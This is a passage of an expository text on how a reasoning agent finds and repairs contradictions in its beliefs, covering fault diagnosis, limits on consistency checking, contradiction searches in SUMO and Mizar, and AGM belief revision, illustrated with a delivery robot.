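De Kleer and Williams's program chooses observations by their effect on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible set of faults. Entropy is high when many explanations are about equally likely and low when one has nearly all the probability. For each possible measurement, the program works out the average entropy that would remain afterwards, and recommends the measurement that leaves the least. The best ones tend to split the explanations into groups of equal probability.

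By this standard, the caretaker should check the night lock before the door. The lock is off with probability 0.48, almost the same as a fair coin toss, so checking it removes about 1.00 bit of uncertainty, compared with about 0.85 for the door. But entropy measures progress towards identifying every failed belief, and the robot may only need to know whether it can drive through. In that case, it is better to check the door.

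De Kleer and Williams's main example shows why it can be risky to stop checking early. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, should each produce 6. One adder, A1, adds the results of M1 and M2, and another, A2, adds those of M2 and M3, so both sums should be 12. Each component fails with probability 0.01. The program's estimates change as the measurements come in:

1. A1's output is 10. The likeliest suspects are A1, M1 and M2, each with probability 0.323.
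2. A2's output is 12, as predicted. If M2 alone were faulty, this sum would normally be wrong too. A1 and M1 now have probability 0.478 each.
3. M1's output is 6, as it should be. The probability that A1 alone is faulty rises to 0.942.
4. M2's output is 4, so M2 is faulty after all, and so is at least one other component.
5. M3's output is 6. The likeliest explanation, with probability 0.970, is now that M2 and A2 are both faulty.

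A2 had added 2 too many, which hid M2's error. De Kleer and Williams suggest that a program could stop measuring when one explanation's probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would have serious consequences. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would have stopped after the third measurement and identified A1 as faulty, though A1 was working.

A measurement can even rule out every explanation on the list. Reiter considers the same circuit after the first two measurements, when there are four diagnoses, each with one or two faulty components. Under these diagnoses, M2's output would be either 4 or 6. If the measured output is 5, all four are wrong, and four new diagnoses replace them, each with three faulty components.

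### When one fault affects two readings

The figure of 0.72 depends on the assumption that beliefs fail independently. That assumption is false in the case where the robot stored its reader and camera readings at 5:55 and the door shut at 6:00, because the door's closing made both readings out of date at once.

Suppose each reading's total probability of failure is still 0.10, but 0.05 of it comes from a shared fault that makes both wrong, and the remaining failures are independent. The probability that both readings are wrong rises from 0.01 to about 0.053. The probability that belief 3 or 4 has failed falls from 0.72 to 0.36, while the probability that belief 2 has failed rises from 0.33 to 0.67. The most likely explanation changes even though no single belief has become less reliable. A shared fault with a probability of about 0.023 is enough to lower the probability that belief 3 or 4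 has failed to 0.5.

De Kleer and Williams write that their method could handle dependent faults, but would need a great deal of data to do so. A designer may also be unaware of the dependence. However, the caretaker's report rules out the same possibilities whatever the probabilities, because an open door still means that belief 3 or 4 has failed.

Another remedy is to write down the shared assumption. Suppose the robot's list includes a ninth belief, "the stored reader and camera readings are up to date", and beliefs 2 and 6 hold only if it is true. The ninth belief then belongs to both conflicts, so removing it alone is a repair. Reiter's method can find this repair only if the assumption is on the list. Reiter acknowledges this limitation, which comes from requiring a fixed list of components that might fail. That requirement excludes, for example, an accidental connection between two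 wires in a circuit, a fault that an earlier method by Randall Davis could analyse.

### A contradiction far from its source

The robot's conflicts involve four beliefs each, but a chain of reasoning can be much longer. De Kleer and Williams consider four inverters in a row. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so an input of 1 should come out of the fourth inverter as 1. If it comes out as 0, any of the four could be at fault. The best place to measure next is halfway along, between the second and third inverters. If the signal there is correct, the fault is probably in the second half, and if it is wrong, the first half contains a fault.

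Checking the signal halfway along the remaining steps halves the search each time, so about ten checks would locate a single fault in a chain of a thousand steps. A program could search a long derivation the same way by checking a conclusion from the middle, but only if someone can observe whether that conclusion is true. A second fault can also cancel the first, so a correct signal halfway along does not show that every earlier step is sound.

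A contradiction may also appear long after the false belief that caused it. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) describes a tool that applies a sequence of events to a knowledge base one step at a time and reports when the contents first become inconsistent. This identifies the update that completed the contradiction, but that update may be correct. For example, when the robot's reader and camera readings went out of date, the true message about the night lock completed the contradiction, so a robot that discarded the newest sentence would lose a true belief and keep the outdated readings.

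### A rule that lacks an exception

Sometimes the robot should not delete anything, so every repair of this kind is wrong. Suppose an employee working late holds a badge to the reader. The reader turns green and the door opens, although the night lock is on. All the readings are true, and so are beliefs 1 and 5. Belief 3, "if the night lock is on, the door is shut", is false because it leaves out badge holders.

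Removing belief 3 makes the list consistent and gives the right answer about the door. But the rule was useful. On an ordinary night, with the lock on and the reader red, the robot would no longer have any reason to conclude that the door is shut. A better repair replaces belief 3 with a narrower rule:

If the night lock is on and the reader is not green, the door is shut.

This is consistent with the robot's other seven beliefs and still gives the right answer on an ordinary night. The hitting-set method can't propose it, because the method only selects which existing sentences to keep. Fault probabilities are also misleading here, because they represent a rule's failure as a rare accident, whereas belief 3 will fail every time someone stays late with a badge.

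The contradiction also doesn't show which rule needs the exception. Somebody has to find out how the door works to determine that. In another building, the night lock might override the reader, and belief 1 would need the extra condition instead. The robot would then still have to explain the camera's report.

The contradiction may even be due to something that no stored sentence mentions. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations of where an eighth would have to be led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the theory, astronomers tried the same approach and proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun. No such planet existed, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later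 explained the orbit.

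## What an agent can check about its own consistency

Reiter's method for listing repairs relies on a theorem prover that always determines whether a list of beliefs is consistent. The delivery robot's beliefs are easy to check because there are only 64 possible worlds to test. Longer lists can take too long to check, and for some kinds of belief no program can reliably determine whether a list is consistent.

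### Beliefs without "every" or "some"

The robot's beliefs are *propositional*, meaning that they only join basic statements with words such as "not" and "if". A propositional list has finitely many possible worlds, so a program can always check whether the list is consistent by testing each world. But each new basic statement doubles the number of worlds. With 100 basic statements there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that tested a billion worlds a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

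Practical programs avoid testing every world by working out what the beliefs on the list imply. If the reader is green and the night lock is on, belief 1 implies that the door is open and belief 3 implies that it is shut, which rules out all 64 worlds at once. Such programs can check many lists far longer than the robot's. But nobody has found a method that is fast on every list, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

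Some contradictions that are obvious to a person are hard for a program to prove. Suppose that, according to a list, each of eleven parcels is in one of ten lockers and no two parcels share a locker. A person can see the contradiction by counting. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest proof of this contradiction using only resolution, the rule of inference behind Green's QA3, grows exponentially with the number of lockers.

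### Beliefs about every parcel

Most useful knowledge bases also contain general sentences such as "every parcel has a recipient". First-order logic, the standard logic for such sentences, uses variables that range over all the things in a world. A world can now contain infinitely many things, and some consistent lists have only infinite models. Take these three sentences about a queue of parcels:

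- Every parcel is ahead of some parcel.
- No parcel is ahead of itself.
- If one parcel is ahead of another, and that one is ahead of a third, then the first is ahead of the third.

All three can be true together only if the queue is endless, so a program that looked for a model with one parcel, then two, then three, and so on would search forever.

Contradictions are easier to confirm than consistency. Every contradictory list of beliefs in first-order logic has a finite proof of its contradiction, so a program that tries all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find one. If the list is consistent, the program never stops, and failing to find a contradiction after any amount of time doesn't show that none exists.

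No program can recognise every consistent list of first-order sentences. For any computer program, we can write first-order sentences that describe how it runs, then add a sentence stating that it never stops. The list is contradictory exactly when the program does stop. A test that recognised every consistent list could therefore tell which programs run forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs.

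A designer can get a guaranteed consistency check by restricting what the agent can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists some mathematical theories for which a program can settle every question, including arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and Euclidean geometry. Knowledge bases usually use a *description logic*, a restricted language for describing classes of things. In *Reasoning Support for Expressive Ontology Languages Using a Theorem Prover*, Horrocks and Voronkov point out that the restrictions rule out some definitions. The description logics they discuss could not define an uncle as a parent's brother, for example.

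Contradictions are harder to find in languages that go beyond first-order logic. Horrocks and Voronkov show that arithmetic becomes expressible if the language allows variables that stand for lists of any length. No procedure is then sure to find every contradiction, even with unlimited time.

### Why a system cannot prove its own consistency

Many agents cannot replace the search for contradictions with a single proof that their beliefs are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if a system F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, F cannot prove the sentence "F is consistent". The theorem applies to the car in the 5-and-10 parable, whose knowledge includes Peano Arithmetic, but not to the robot's eight beliefs, which contain no arithmetic.

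The argument starts from a sentence G that F can prove equivalent to "F does not prove G".

1. Suppose F proved G. F could then check that proof, and so prove "F proves G". But G is equivalent to the denial of that sentence, so F would contradict itself.
2. Hence, if F is consistent, F does not prove G.
3. F contains enough arithmetic to carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves "if F is consistent, then F does not prove G", which amounts to "if F is consistent, then G".
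4. If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G, and by step 1 it would be contradictory.

The result also follows from Löb's theorem, with a contradiction such as 0 = 1 in place of φ.

If a designer tries to make an agent trust itself by adding the belief "my beliefs, including this one, are consistent," the agent's beliefs become contradictory, even if every earlier belief was true. The enlarged system can prove its own consistency in one line, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is contradictory. It can then also prove that any plan works. Adding "my other beliefs are consistent" does no harm if those beliefs are all true, but it gives the agent no assurance that the enlarged list is consistent. Adding a further belief to cover that list produces a longer list with the same problem.

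A proof of its own consistency would not reassure an agent that doubted its beliefs, because a contradictory system proves every sentence, including "I am consistent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also stresses that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns proofs inside one formal system. People can often argue convincingly from outside a system that it is consistent, and a second program could do the same if its assumptions can be trusted.

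There are technical ways around the theorem, but they give up something important. The logician Dan Willard constructed weak systems of arithmetic that prove their own consistency but cannot prove that multiplying two numbers always gives a number. Another way is to change what counts as a proof. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser used a definition under which a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its denial comes earlier in the list of all proofs. With that definition, ordinary arithmetic can prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1 that counts. This does not protect against a contradiction, because a real proof of 0 = 1 would not count if it came after a proof of 0 ≠ 1.

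### Coming to distrust a contradictory theory

An agent that cannot prove its beliefs consistent might still estimate the probability that they are. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises it each day as a slow prover turns out theorems. The paper treats the probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. It requires, roughly, that no trader with a quickly computable strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits.

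Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of contradictory theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm's probability for "Tₙ is contradictory" on day n approaches 1 as n grows. This holds even if the shortest contradiction in Tₙ would take the prover far more than n days to reach. Every contradictory theory has a finite proof of its contradiction, so each share in "Tₙ is contradictory" eventually pays $1. If the price stayed well below $1, a trader could profit without limit by buying these shares.

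A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would also eventually reject each of these theories. Garrabrant and colleagues make this comparison and note that such a program would keep accepting contradictory theories for a long time.

The algorithm also assigns probabilities to the consistency of its own axioms. If they are consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns at step n to their having no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows, but its probability that no such proof exists at any length stays below 1, even in the limit.

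We can conclude little about one particular robot from these results, because they describe long-run behavior over a series of theories with a pattern to learn. For a single knowledge base, the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm will eventually distrust it if it is contradictory. The program that waits for a proof of a contradiction does that too. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

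### Searching a large knowledge base in pieces

No test can confirm consistency in general, so the people who maintain large knowledge bases look for contradictions and repair the ones they find. Much of this work concerns SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology. An *ontology* here is a vocabulary for some part of the world, together with sentences that relate its terms, such as "every storm is a weather system". SUMO has about 20,000 concepts and 80,000 statements, all written by hand. In *Consistency Checking of Semantic Web Ontologies*, Baclawski, Kokar and colleagues consider such checks especially important when autonomous software agents will reason from an ontology.

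Horrocks and Voronkov tested several early versions of SUMO with the theorem prover Vampire and found contradictions in all of them. One contradiction, in the July 2004 version, follows from only four sentences. Two of them classed SUMO's list-making function as a relation that takes any number of arguments and as a "total-valued" relation. The other two were rules. One implied that a relation of the first kind has no fixed number of arguments, and the other implied that a total-valued relation has a fixed number.

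They found another contradiction in an ontology of terrorism with about 18,000 axioms. The ontology used the same name for two attacks, and listed 0 deaths for one and 2 for the other. These two records were consistent on their own, because nothing in them prevented an attack from having two death counts. But another axiom defined the count as the number of victims who died, so the ontology implied that 0 = 2. Vampire found the contradiction in 1.7 seconds, generating more than 60,000 formulas in the process.

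Searching for any contradiction is harder than answering a question, because a program can use the question to pick out relevant beliefs. Trying to prove something specific can help with this. In prover competitions, some programs found no contradictions when they checked a large knowledge base as a whole, but came across some while trying to prove a specific statement, because they had selected a small set of relevant sentences.

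In 2017 Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, turned this into a method:

1. Choose a symbol, such as the name of a relation, as a starting point.
2. Take one or more sentences that contain it.
3. Add the sentences that seem to define the symbols in those sentences, then the ones that define the symbols in the added sentences, and so on up to a limit. The program guesses that a sentence defines the rarest symbol in it.
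4. Give the resulting subset to a theorem prover for a few seconds.

If any subset is contradictory, so is the whole knowledge base. But a contradictory knowledge base can have consistent subsets, as the robot's beliefs show. Starting from "reader", this method collects only beliefs 1 and 2, which are consistent. Starting from the lock, the camera, the delivery or the battery also gives a consistent subset. Only starting from "door", which appears in four beliefs, gives a subset that contains both sides of the conflict.

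The same thing happened with SUMO. Schulz and colleagues used a translation of its 2010 release into 55,588 first-order formulas. They chose 600 common symbols, 600 rare ones and 600 at random, built 27 subsets from each, and gave a prover called E three seconds per subset.

| Starting symbols | Subsets found consistent | Subsets found contradictory | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 4,024 | 623 | 11,553 |
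| Random | 1,577 | 19 | 14,604 |
| Rarest | 965 | 11 | 15,224 |

E found 653 contradictory subsets. The set of axioms used in each proof is its *core*, and there were 67 different cores. All 67 contained the same axiom, a faulty definition of the union of two classes.

Schulz and colleagues attribute the error to the relation "instance", which the definition used where it should have used "member". The formula they print also misplaces a condition. It makes U the union of A and B exactly when this conditional holds: *if* A, B and U are all sets or classes, then their contents match in a certain way. When A is a shoe, the "if" part is false, so the conditional is true whatever U is. Everything is therefore the union of the shoe and B, and since two things can have only one union, everything is identical to everything else.

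After removing the axiom, the researchers found no more contradictions and called SUMO consistent to the best of their knowledge. However, about 85 per cent of the tests in the table had ended without an answer, so SUMO may still contain contradictions that the tests did not find.

Schulz and colleagues also tried the method on part of OpenCyc, a public version of another large common-sense knowledge base called Cyc, and found two contradictions. One had a core of seven axioms, two of which confused things that exist in time with regions of the Earth. The other had a core of twenty axioms, including two that confused things that exist in time with physical parts, but they could not tell whether those two caused the contradiction.

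### How much a partial search misses

The SUMO and OpenCyc results don't show how many contradictions the method missed, because nobody knew how many there were. The team got closer to an answer with Mizar, a library of formal mathematics. They expected the intact library to be free of contradictions, because earlier experiments had run for several weeks on a 64-core machine without finding one. The new method tested 286,614 subsets for ten seconds each and also found none.

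They then deliberately deleted the assumption that something is not empty or not zero from more than 6,000 statements in the library, imitating a common mistake in formal mathematics. One altered statement implied that every natural number has an element, which is false because in Mizar numbers are sets and zero is the empty set.

E had 30 seconds for each of 3,600 subsets and proved 2,312 of them contradictory. Just eight damaged statements caused all of these contradictions. The researchers had kept the originals, so a program could restore the eight and run the search again. The second round found 853 contradictory subsets and 18 more damaged statements. After the seventh round, E found only one more contradiction, in the eleventh round, and it took 29.5 of the 30 seconds.

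At that point 3,590 of the 3,600 subsets still contained at least one damaged statement, but someone using only E would have had good reason to think the library was repaired. With the same time limit, Vampire found contradictions in 297 of the subsets where E no longer found any. The two provers together identified 82 damaged statements, and 3,188 others remained.

The experiment shows that a search can fail to find a contradiction because the prover has reached its limit. It does not show how many contradictions were left, because some of the damaged statements may be true without the missing assumption, and others may be false without causing a contradiction that either prover could reach. Repairing the statements also required a program with a list of the correct versions, which an agent with contradictory beliefs does not have.

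### Tracing a contradiction to a faulty rule

*Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, a later study by Pease and Schulz, applied the method to all of SUMO, which became 2,094,675 formulas when translated into first-order logic. A laptop took a few hours to generate 45,387 test theories, each a different subset of a few hundred to tens of thousands of formulas. Running Vampire on all of them took more than a day. In one, Vampire found a contradiction with a 120-step proof.

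Most of the proof is about weather. Put simply, it combines these claims:

- Cyclonic storms are a natural hazard in the Southern Ocean, so at some time there is such a storm.
- A storm is a weather system, and every weather system has an airstream.
- An airstream is a region, and every region has something physical in it.
- Anything located in an airstream is a gas.
- The United Nations is physical, but it is a collection, so it cannot be a gas.

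Pease and Schulz used what they call *proof ablation* to find out which claims mattered. A program removes one of the hand-written axioms in the proof, and the prover tries to derive the contradiction again from the rest. If it succeeds, the removed axiom was not essential.

The axioms about the United Nations were not essential to the contradiction, because any other collection, such as the United States Minor Outlying Islands, could take its place. The rule that anything located in an airstream is a gas was essential, and a person reading it can see that it is wrong, since a bird can be located in an airstream. The rule should have used the relation "part", because the parts of an airstream are gas. With that change, E and Vampire no longer found the contradiction.

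Ablation alone did not find the mistake, because removing the true statement about storms in the Southern Ocean also removes the contradiction. Nothing else in SUMO led the prover to derive that an airstream exists, so the statement looked as essential as the faulty rule. Similarly, removing either belief 3 or belief 4 ends the robot's contradiction, although either belief may be true.

The repair may be incomplete. Nothing in the list above places the United Nations in an airstream. Pease and Schulz write only that it could be the thing there, and they call their account an approximation. Their printed rule may explain the contradiction, because it uses two different variables: if AIR is located in an airstream, then AR is a gas. *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory* (Brown, Pease and Urban, 2023) explains that a variable in SUMO without "every" or "some" means "every". The printed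 rule therefore makes everything a gas, including the United Nations, as soon as anything is in an airstream. This may be a misprint. If SUMO had the same error, replacing "located" with "part" would have stopped the provers from reaching the contradiction but left the rule's conclusion uncorrected.

### Recognising a vacuous proof

An agent that cannot rule out contradictions can at least examine the proofs it acts on. Like QA3, most modern provers start by denying the goal and then look for a contradiction. If the proof never uses the denied goal, the stored sentences contradict one another and the proof is vacuous. Pease and Schulz point out that this is easy to check, because most leading provers list the sentences a proof uses.

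The check distinguishes two of the earlier robot examples. The proof that driving through the door delivers the parcel uses the denied goal. A proof that the battery is flat can be completed without the denied goal. An agent should discard a proof like that and treat it as a sign that its beliefs need repair.

The check is not foolproof, because a proof can use the denied goal and still depend on contradictory premises. Give the robot two more beliefs: "if the battery is charged and the door is shut, the warning light is on", and "if the warning light is on, the door is shut". A prover could then reason as follows:

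1. Assume that the battery is charged.
2. By beliefs 3 and 4, the door is shut.
3. So the warning light is on, and therefore the door is shut.
4. By beliefs 1 and 2, the door is open. This contradicts step 3, so the battery is flat.

This proof has unnecessary steps, but every step is valid and it uses the assumption in step 1. Pease and Schulz write that when a proof involves the denied goal, one *assumes* that the axioms it used are consistent. An agent could test whether they are by giving the prover those axioms without the denied goal. In this case the prover would find the contradiction among beliefs 1 to 4. The test also helps with Hewitt's worry about derivations too convoluted for people to inspect, since a proof usually involves far fewer sentences than the whole knowledge base. But the test is a search, so finding no contradiction proves the axioms consistent only where the language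 allows a complete check.

The robot still gets conflicting answers about the door under the stricter test, because it can prove that the door is open from one consistent set of beliefs and that the door is shut from another.

### Why SUMO stayed useful

Pease and Schulz report that people used SUMO "productively and accurately" while it still contained undiscovered contradictions, and they give two reasons. First, a proof that really depends on its goal uses only part of the knowledge base, so a contradiction elsewhere does not affect it. Second, the contradictions were few and took long chains of reasoning to find. The maintainers usually found just a few each year, and earlier provers had never reached them.

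The explanation is plausible, and it matches how the robot can report its battery level correctly while its beliefs about the door conflict. But it fits some periods of SUMO's history better than others. The 2004 contradiction involved only four sentences, and Vampire could find it within seconds. Pease and Schulz give no figures for how accurate SUMO's answers were, and SUMO's standing test set has only about 50 hand-written problems.

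A better prover, like extra computing time, can also enable an agent to derive a previously hidden contradiction. The airstream rule would have been a problem even in a consistent knowledge base, because an agent told that a bird is in an airstream could validly infer that the bird is a gas.

### When the prover checks a translation

Every prover in these studies worked on a translation of SUMO, produced by a program because SUMO's own language goes beyond first-order logic. The translation may change SUMO's meaning, so it may introduce contradictions that are absent from the original or lose some that are there.

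Brown and colleagues give an example of such a loss. In one SUMO test problem, an object belongs to the class of planets that are Earth-like, and the task is to determine whether it is a planet. The answer is yes, but the first-order translation left out the description of the class, which was the only basis for that answer, because it could not express "the class of things such that …". A contradiction that depended on the description would have been lost in the same way. Brown and colleagues translate more of SUMO into a stronger logic to extend the search to such sentences, though they still leave out its statements about time, possibility and probability.

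A translation can go wrong without losing any sentences, as SUMO's treatment of belief and time shows. SUMO can state that Ben believes that Bill loves Mary, or that Bill loved Mary during 2009, by placing one sentence inside another. In *Higher-Order Aspects and Context in SUMO*, Benzmüller and Pease (2012) warn that this partly conflicts with classical logic and can produce counterintuitive results. In a classical logic with only two truth values, any true sentence can replace any other. If Ben believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and Bill does love Mary, it follows that Ben believes that Bill loves Mary, even if Ben has never heard of either of them. To avoid this, Benzmüller and Pease propose translating SUMO into a logic designed for statements about belief and time.

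A consistency check may miss a fault in an agent's general rules until particular facts are added. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, took a small part of SUMO in a translation they knew to be unfaithful and proved that it had a model, which is the usual standard for consistency. When they added a few particular facts that seemed compatible with the rest, theorem provers quickly found the problem. For instance, the general rules about belief may be consistent by themselves, but not together with the facts that Ben believes that 2 + 2 = 4, that Bill loves Mary, and that Ben does not believe that Bill loves Mary.

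Benzmüller and Ziener therefore recommend including particular facts in consistency checks, especially when nobody has shown that the translation is faithful. The delivery robot needs the same precaution, even though its beliefs require no translation. Its four rules (beliefs 1, 3, 5 and 7) are consistent, even with the battery reading added, so an engineer who checked them before switching the robot on would have found no contradiction. The contradiction appears only when the robot stores that the night lock is on and that either the reader is green or the camera reports an open door.

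## Withdrawing beliefs to restore consistency

Once the delivery robot has found the contradiction, it can remove beliefs until the rest are consistent. Any of its six minimal repairs would work, so it needs a principle for choosing among them. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such principles since the 1980s under the name *belief revision*, changing beliefs because new information shows that some were wrong.

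### Adding, giving up and revising beliefs

The standard theory, AGM, is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in a 1985 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces part of the theory to Alchourrón and Makinson's earlier work on how legal codes change.

AGM describes an agent by its *belief set*, which contains every logical consequence of what it believes. No real reasoner holds all of these. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read the belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has noticed. The theory has three operations:

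- *Expansion* adds a sentence and everything that now follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction* gives up a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision* adds a sentence and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two. To accept p, the agent first gives up "not p" and then adds p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose the robot has only beliefs 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which are consistent and entail that the door is open. A caretaker then reports that it is shut. The same method works on a plain list of beliefs, where it is easier to follow:

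1. The robot finds the largest parts of its list that do not entail "the door is open". There are four, and each leaves out one of beliefs 1 and 2 and one of beliefs 5 and 6.
2. It selects the best of the four. If it trusts its rules more than its readings, it selects the part that leaves out beliefs 2 and 6.
3. If several parts tie for best, it keeps only the beliefs they share. A robot that could not choose between giving up belief 1 and belief 2 would give up both.
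4. It adds "the door is shut".

AGM also sets out postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. The main ones are:

- The agent believes the new sentence afterwards.
- The result is consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
- If the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all.
- Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision.

Two more postulates require the result to include all its own consequences and to contain only beliefs that expansion would also produce. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a revision satisfies all six postulates exactly when some way of selecting the best parts produces it. The postulates therefore allow any way of making the choice in step 2.

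The first postulate is the most controversial because it makes the agent accept all new information, which is a poor rule for a robot with an unreliable camera. In a variant called *semi-revision*, the agent adds the new sentence and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some older ones.

### Ranking beliefs by how reluctantly the agent gives them up

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should rank its beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature would usually outrank single facts because they explain more. The robot would therefore keep the rules about the door and doubt the readings.

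A sentence cannot be more entrenched than any of its consequences, because an agent that gives up a consequence has to give up the sentence too. "The door is open and the battery is charged" is therefore only as entrenched as its less entrenched part.

When the agent gives up a belief p, it keeps another belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Suppose the robot gives up "the door is open". It keeps "the battery is charged" because the battery gauge supports "the door is open or the battery is charged" whether or not the door is open. It drops "driving through delivers the parcel" if its only reason for believing this was that the door was open, because "the door is open or driving through delivers the parcel" is then no more entrenched than "the door is open".

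### Why the agent must keep its original list

AGM's belief sets work badly once they contain a contradiction. By explosion, if an agent has contradictory beliefs, its belief set contains every sentence in the language. A delivery robot with contradictory beliefs about a door and a warehouse robot with contradictory beliefs about a shelf would therefore have the same belief set if they used the same language. That set would contain "the door is open", "the door is not open", "the shelf is full" and "the shelf is not full", and it would not show which sentences either robot started from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all distinctions have then been lost, and removing sentences cannot restore them.

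A *belief base* avoids this problem. It lists only the beliefs that the agent holds independently, such as the robot's eight, and leaves out their consequences. Two belief bases can each contain a contradiction and still differ, so an agent can repair each in its own way. This repair is called *consolidation*. To perform semi-revision on a belief base, the agent adds the new sentence and then consolidates.

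Even two consistent lists of beliefs with the same consequences can require different changes. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

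Belief sets also cause problems in the simplest kind of change. Under AGM's most debated postulate, *recovery*, an agent that gives up a belief and then accepts it again regains all its old beliefs. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. A reliable source then reports that she had a child. Under recovery, the reader would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, though the only evidence for either was the novel. Contraction on a list need not have this effect.

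A program that stores its conclusions has to mark which beliefs it was given and which it derived, as truth maintenance systems do. Otherwise, a conclusion it drew from a contradiction, such as "the battery is flat", would remain among its beliefs after the contradiction was removed.

### Two rankings and two plans

Suppose one robot prefers to remove as few beliefs as possible, so it removes either belief 3 or belief 4. If it can't decide between them and follows AGM's cautious rule for ties, it removes both. In all three cases the remaining beliefs entail that the door is open, so the robot drives.

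A second robot ranks its beliefs by how often each kind fails. Its rules come first, then the battery and night lock readings, then the reader and camera readings. It goes down the ranking and keeps each belief that is consistent with those it has already kept:

1. It keeps the rules, which are beliefs 1, 3, 5 and 7.
2. It keeps beliefs 8 and 4. Its beliefs now entail that the door is shut.
3. It rejects beliefs 2 and 6, because either would imply an open door.

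The second robot waits or asks someone to open the door. If the reader and camera are both faulty and the door is shut, the first robot drives into it. If instead the night lock reading is false, the second robot waits in front of an open door.

*Dynamics of Beliefs* justifies the principle of minimal change by pointing out that information takes effort to acquire, so an agent should not throw beliefs away "without any serious reason". This supports only a weak version of the principle, which forbids needless removals. Both robots comply with it, since {4} and {2, 6} are both minimal repairs. A stronger version prefers the repair that removes the fewest sentences, but the effort of acquiring information doesn't show that the smaller repair is more likely to remove the right ones.

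With the failure probabilities used earlier, the first robot is more likely to be right if beliefs fail independently, and the second is more likely to be right if a shared fault often affects both the reader and the camera. The second robot's ranking lets one well-trusted belief outweigh any number of less trusted ones. When failures are independent, this leads the robot to treat beliefs 2 and 6 as false, even though it is more likely that only belief 4 is false.

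Even the weak version of the principle can leave false beliefs in place. In the independent case, the probability that the false beliefs formed a larger combination than any minimal repair was 0.16. A robot that removes only what it must would then keep at least one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that belief revision theory concentrates on consistency rather than truth, and minimal change is best understood as a rule for preserving information. The rule also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. If driving into a shut door does far more damage than waiting, the robot may have good reason to wait even when the door is probably open.

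### Learning that the world has changed

Sometimes the old beliefs were all correct when the agent adopted them. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) say that an agent *revises* its knowledge base when it learns more about a world that has not changed. It *updates* the knowledge base when the world changes, for instance through a robot's own actions. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe updates.

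In a standard example, a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone says there is a book on the table, the agent concludes that there is no magazine. But if someone says they have *just put* a book there, the agent should not conclude this, because a magazine may have been there already.

The difference lies in how the agent treats the worlds it considers possible. At first there are two, one with only a book and one with only a magazine. Revision looks for the worlds with a book that are closest to the original beliefs as a whole. One of the two original worlds already has a book, so revision keeps that one and discards the other. Update changes each world separately, by as little as possible:

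1. The world with only a book stays the same.
2. The world with only a magazine becomes a world with both.
3. The agent is now sure of the book and unsure about the magazine.

A planner needs both update and revision. When the robot switches on the night lock, it should update its beliefs, which STRIPS does simply with add and delete lists. When a caretaker reports that the lock was on all along, the robot should revise its beliefs, because what it believed earlier was false.

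Confusing a change in the world with a correction of an earlier reading causes errors later. Suppose the reader turns red at 6:00 because of a real change, but the robot treats this as a correction of its 5:55 reading. It may record a fault that never happened and trust a working reader less in future. If the robot treats a real correction as a change, it keeps believing that the door was open at 5:55. It also keeps anything it inferred from that belief, such as that a colleague could have gone through.

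Dated sentences, like those in Green's encoding, distinguish revision from update. Learning that the reader was not green at 5:55 requires a revision, while learning that it is not green at 6:00 requires an update. But a sensor that reports a shut door does not show when the door closed, so the robot still has to work out whether its earlier belief was false or has become out of date.

The postulates for update are also less settled than Katsuno and Mendelzon's distinction. In *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994), Friedman and Halpern find that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi compared ten update methods from the literature and found that most violated most of the postulates. They regard this mainly as a problem for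 the postulates, since they consider all but one of the violated postulates undesirable.

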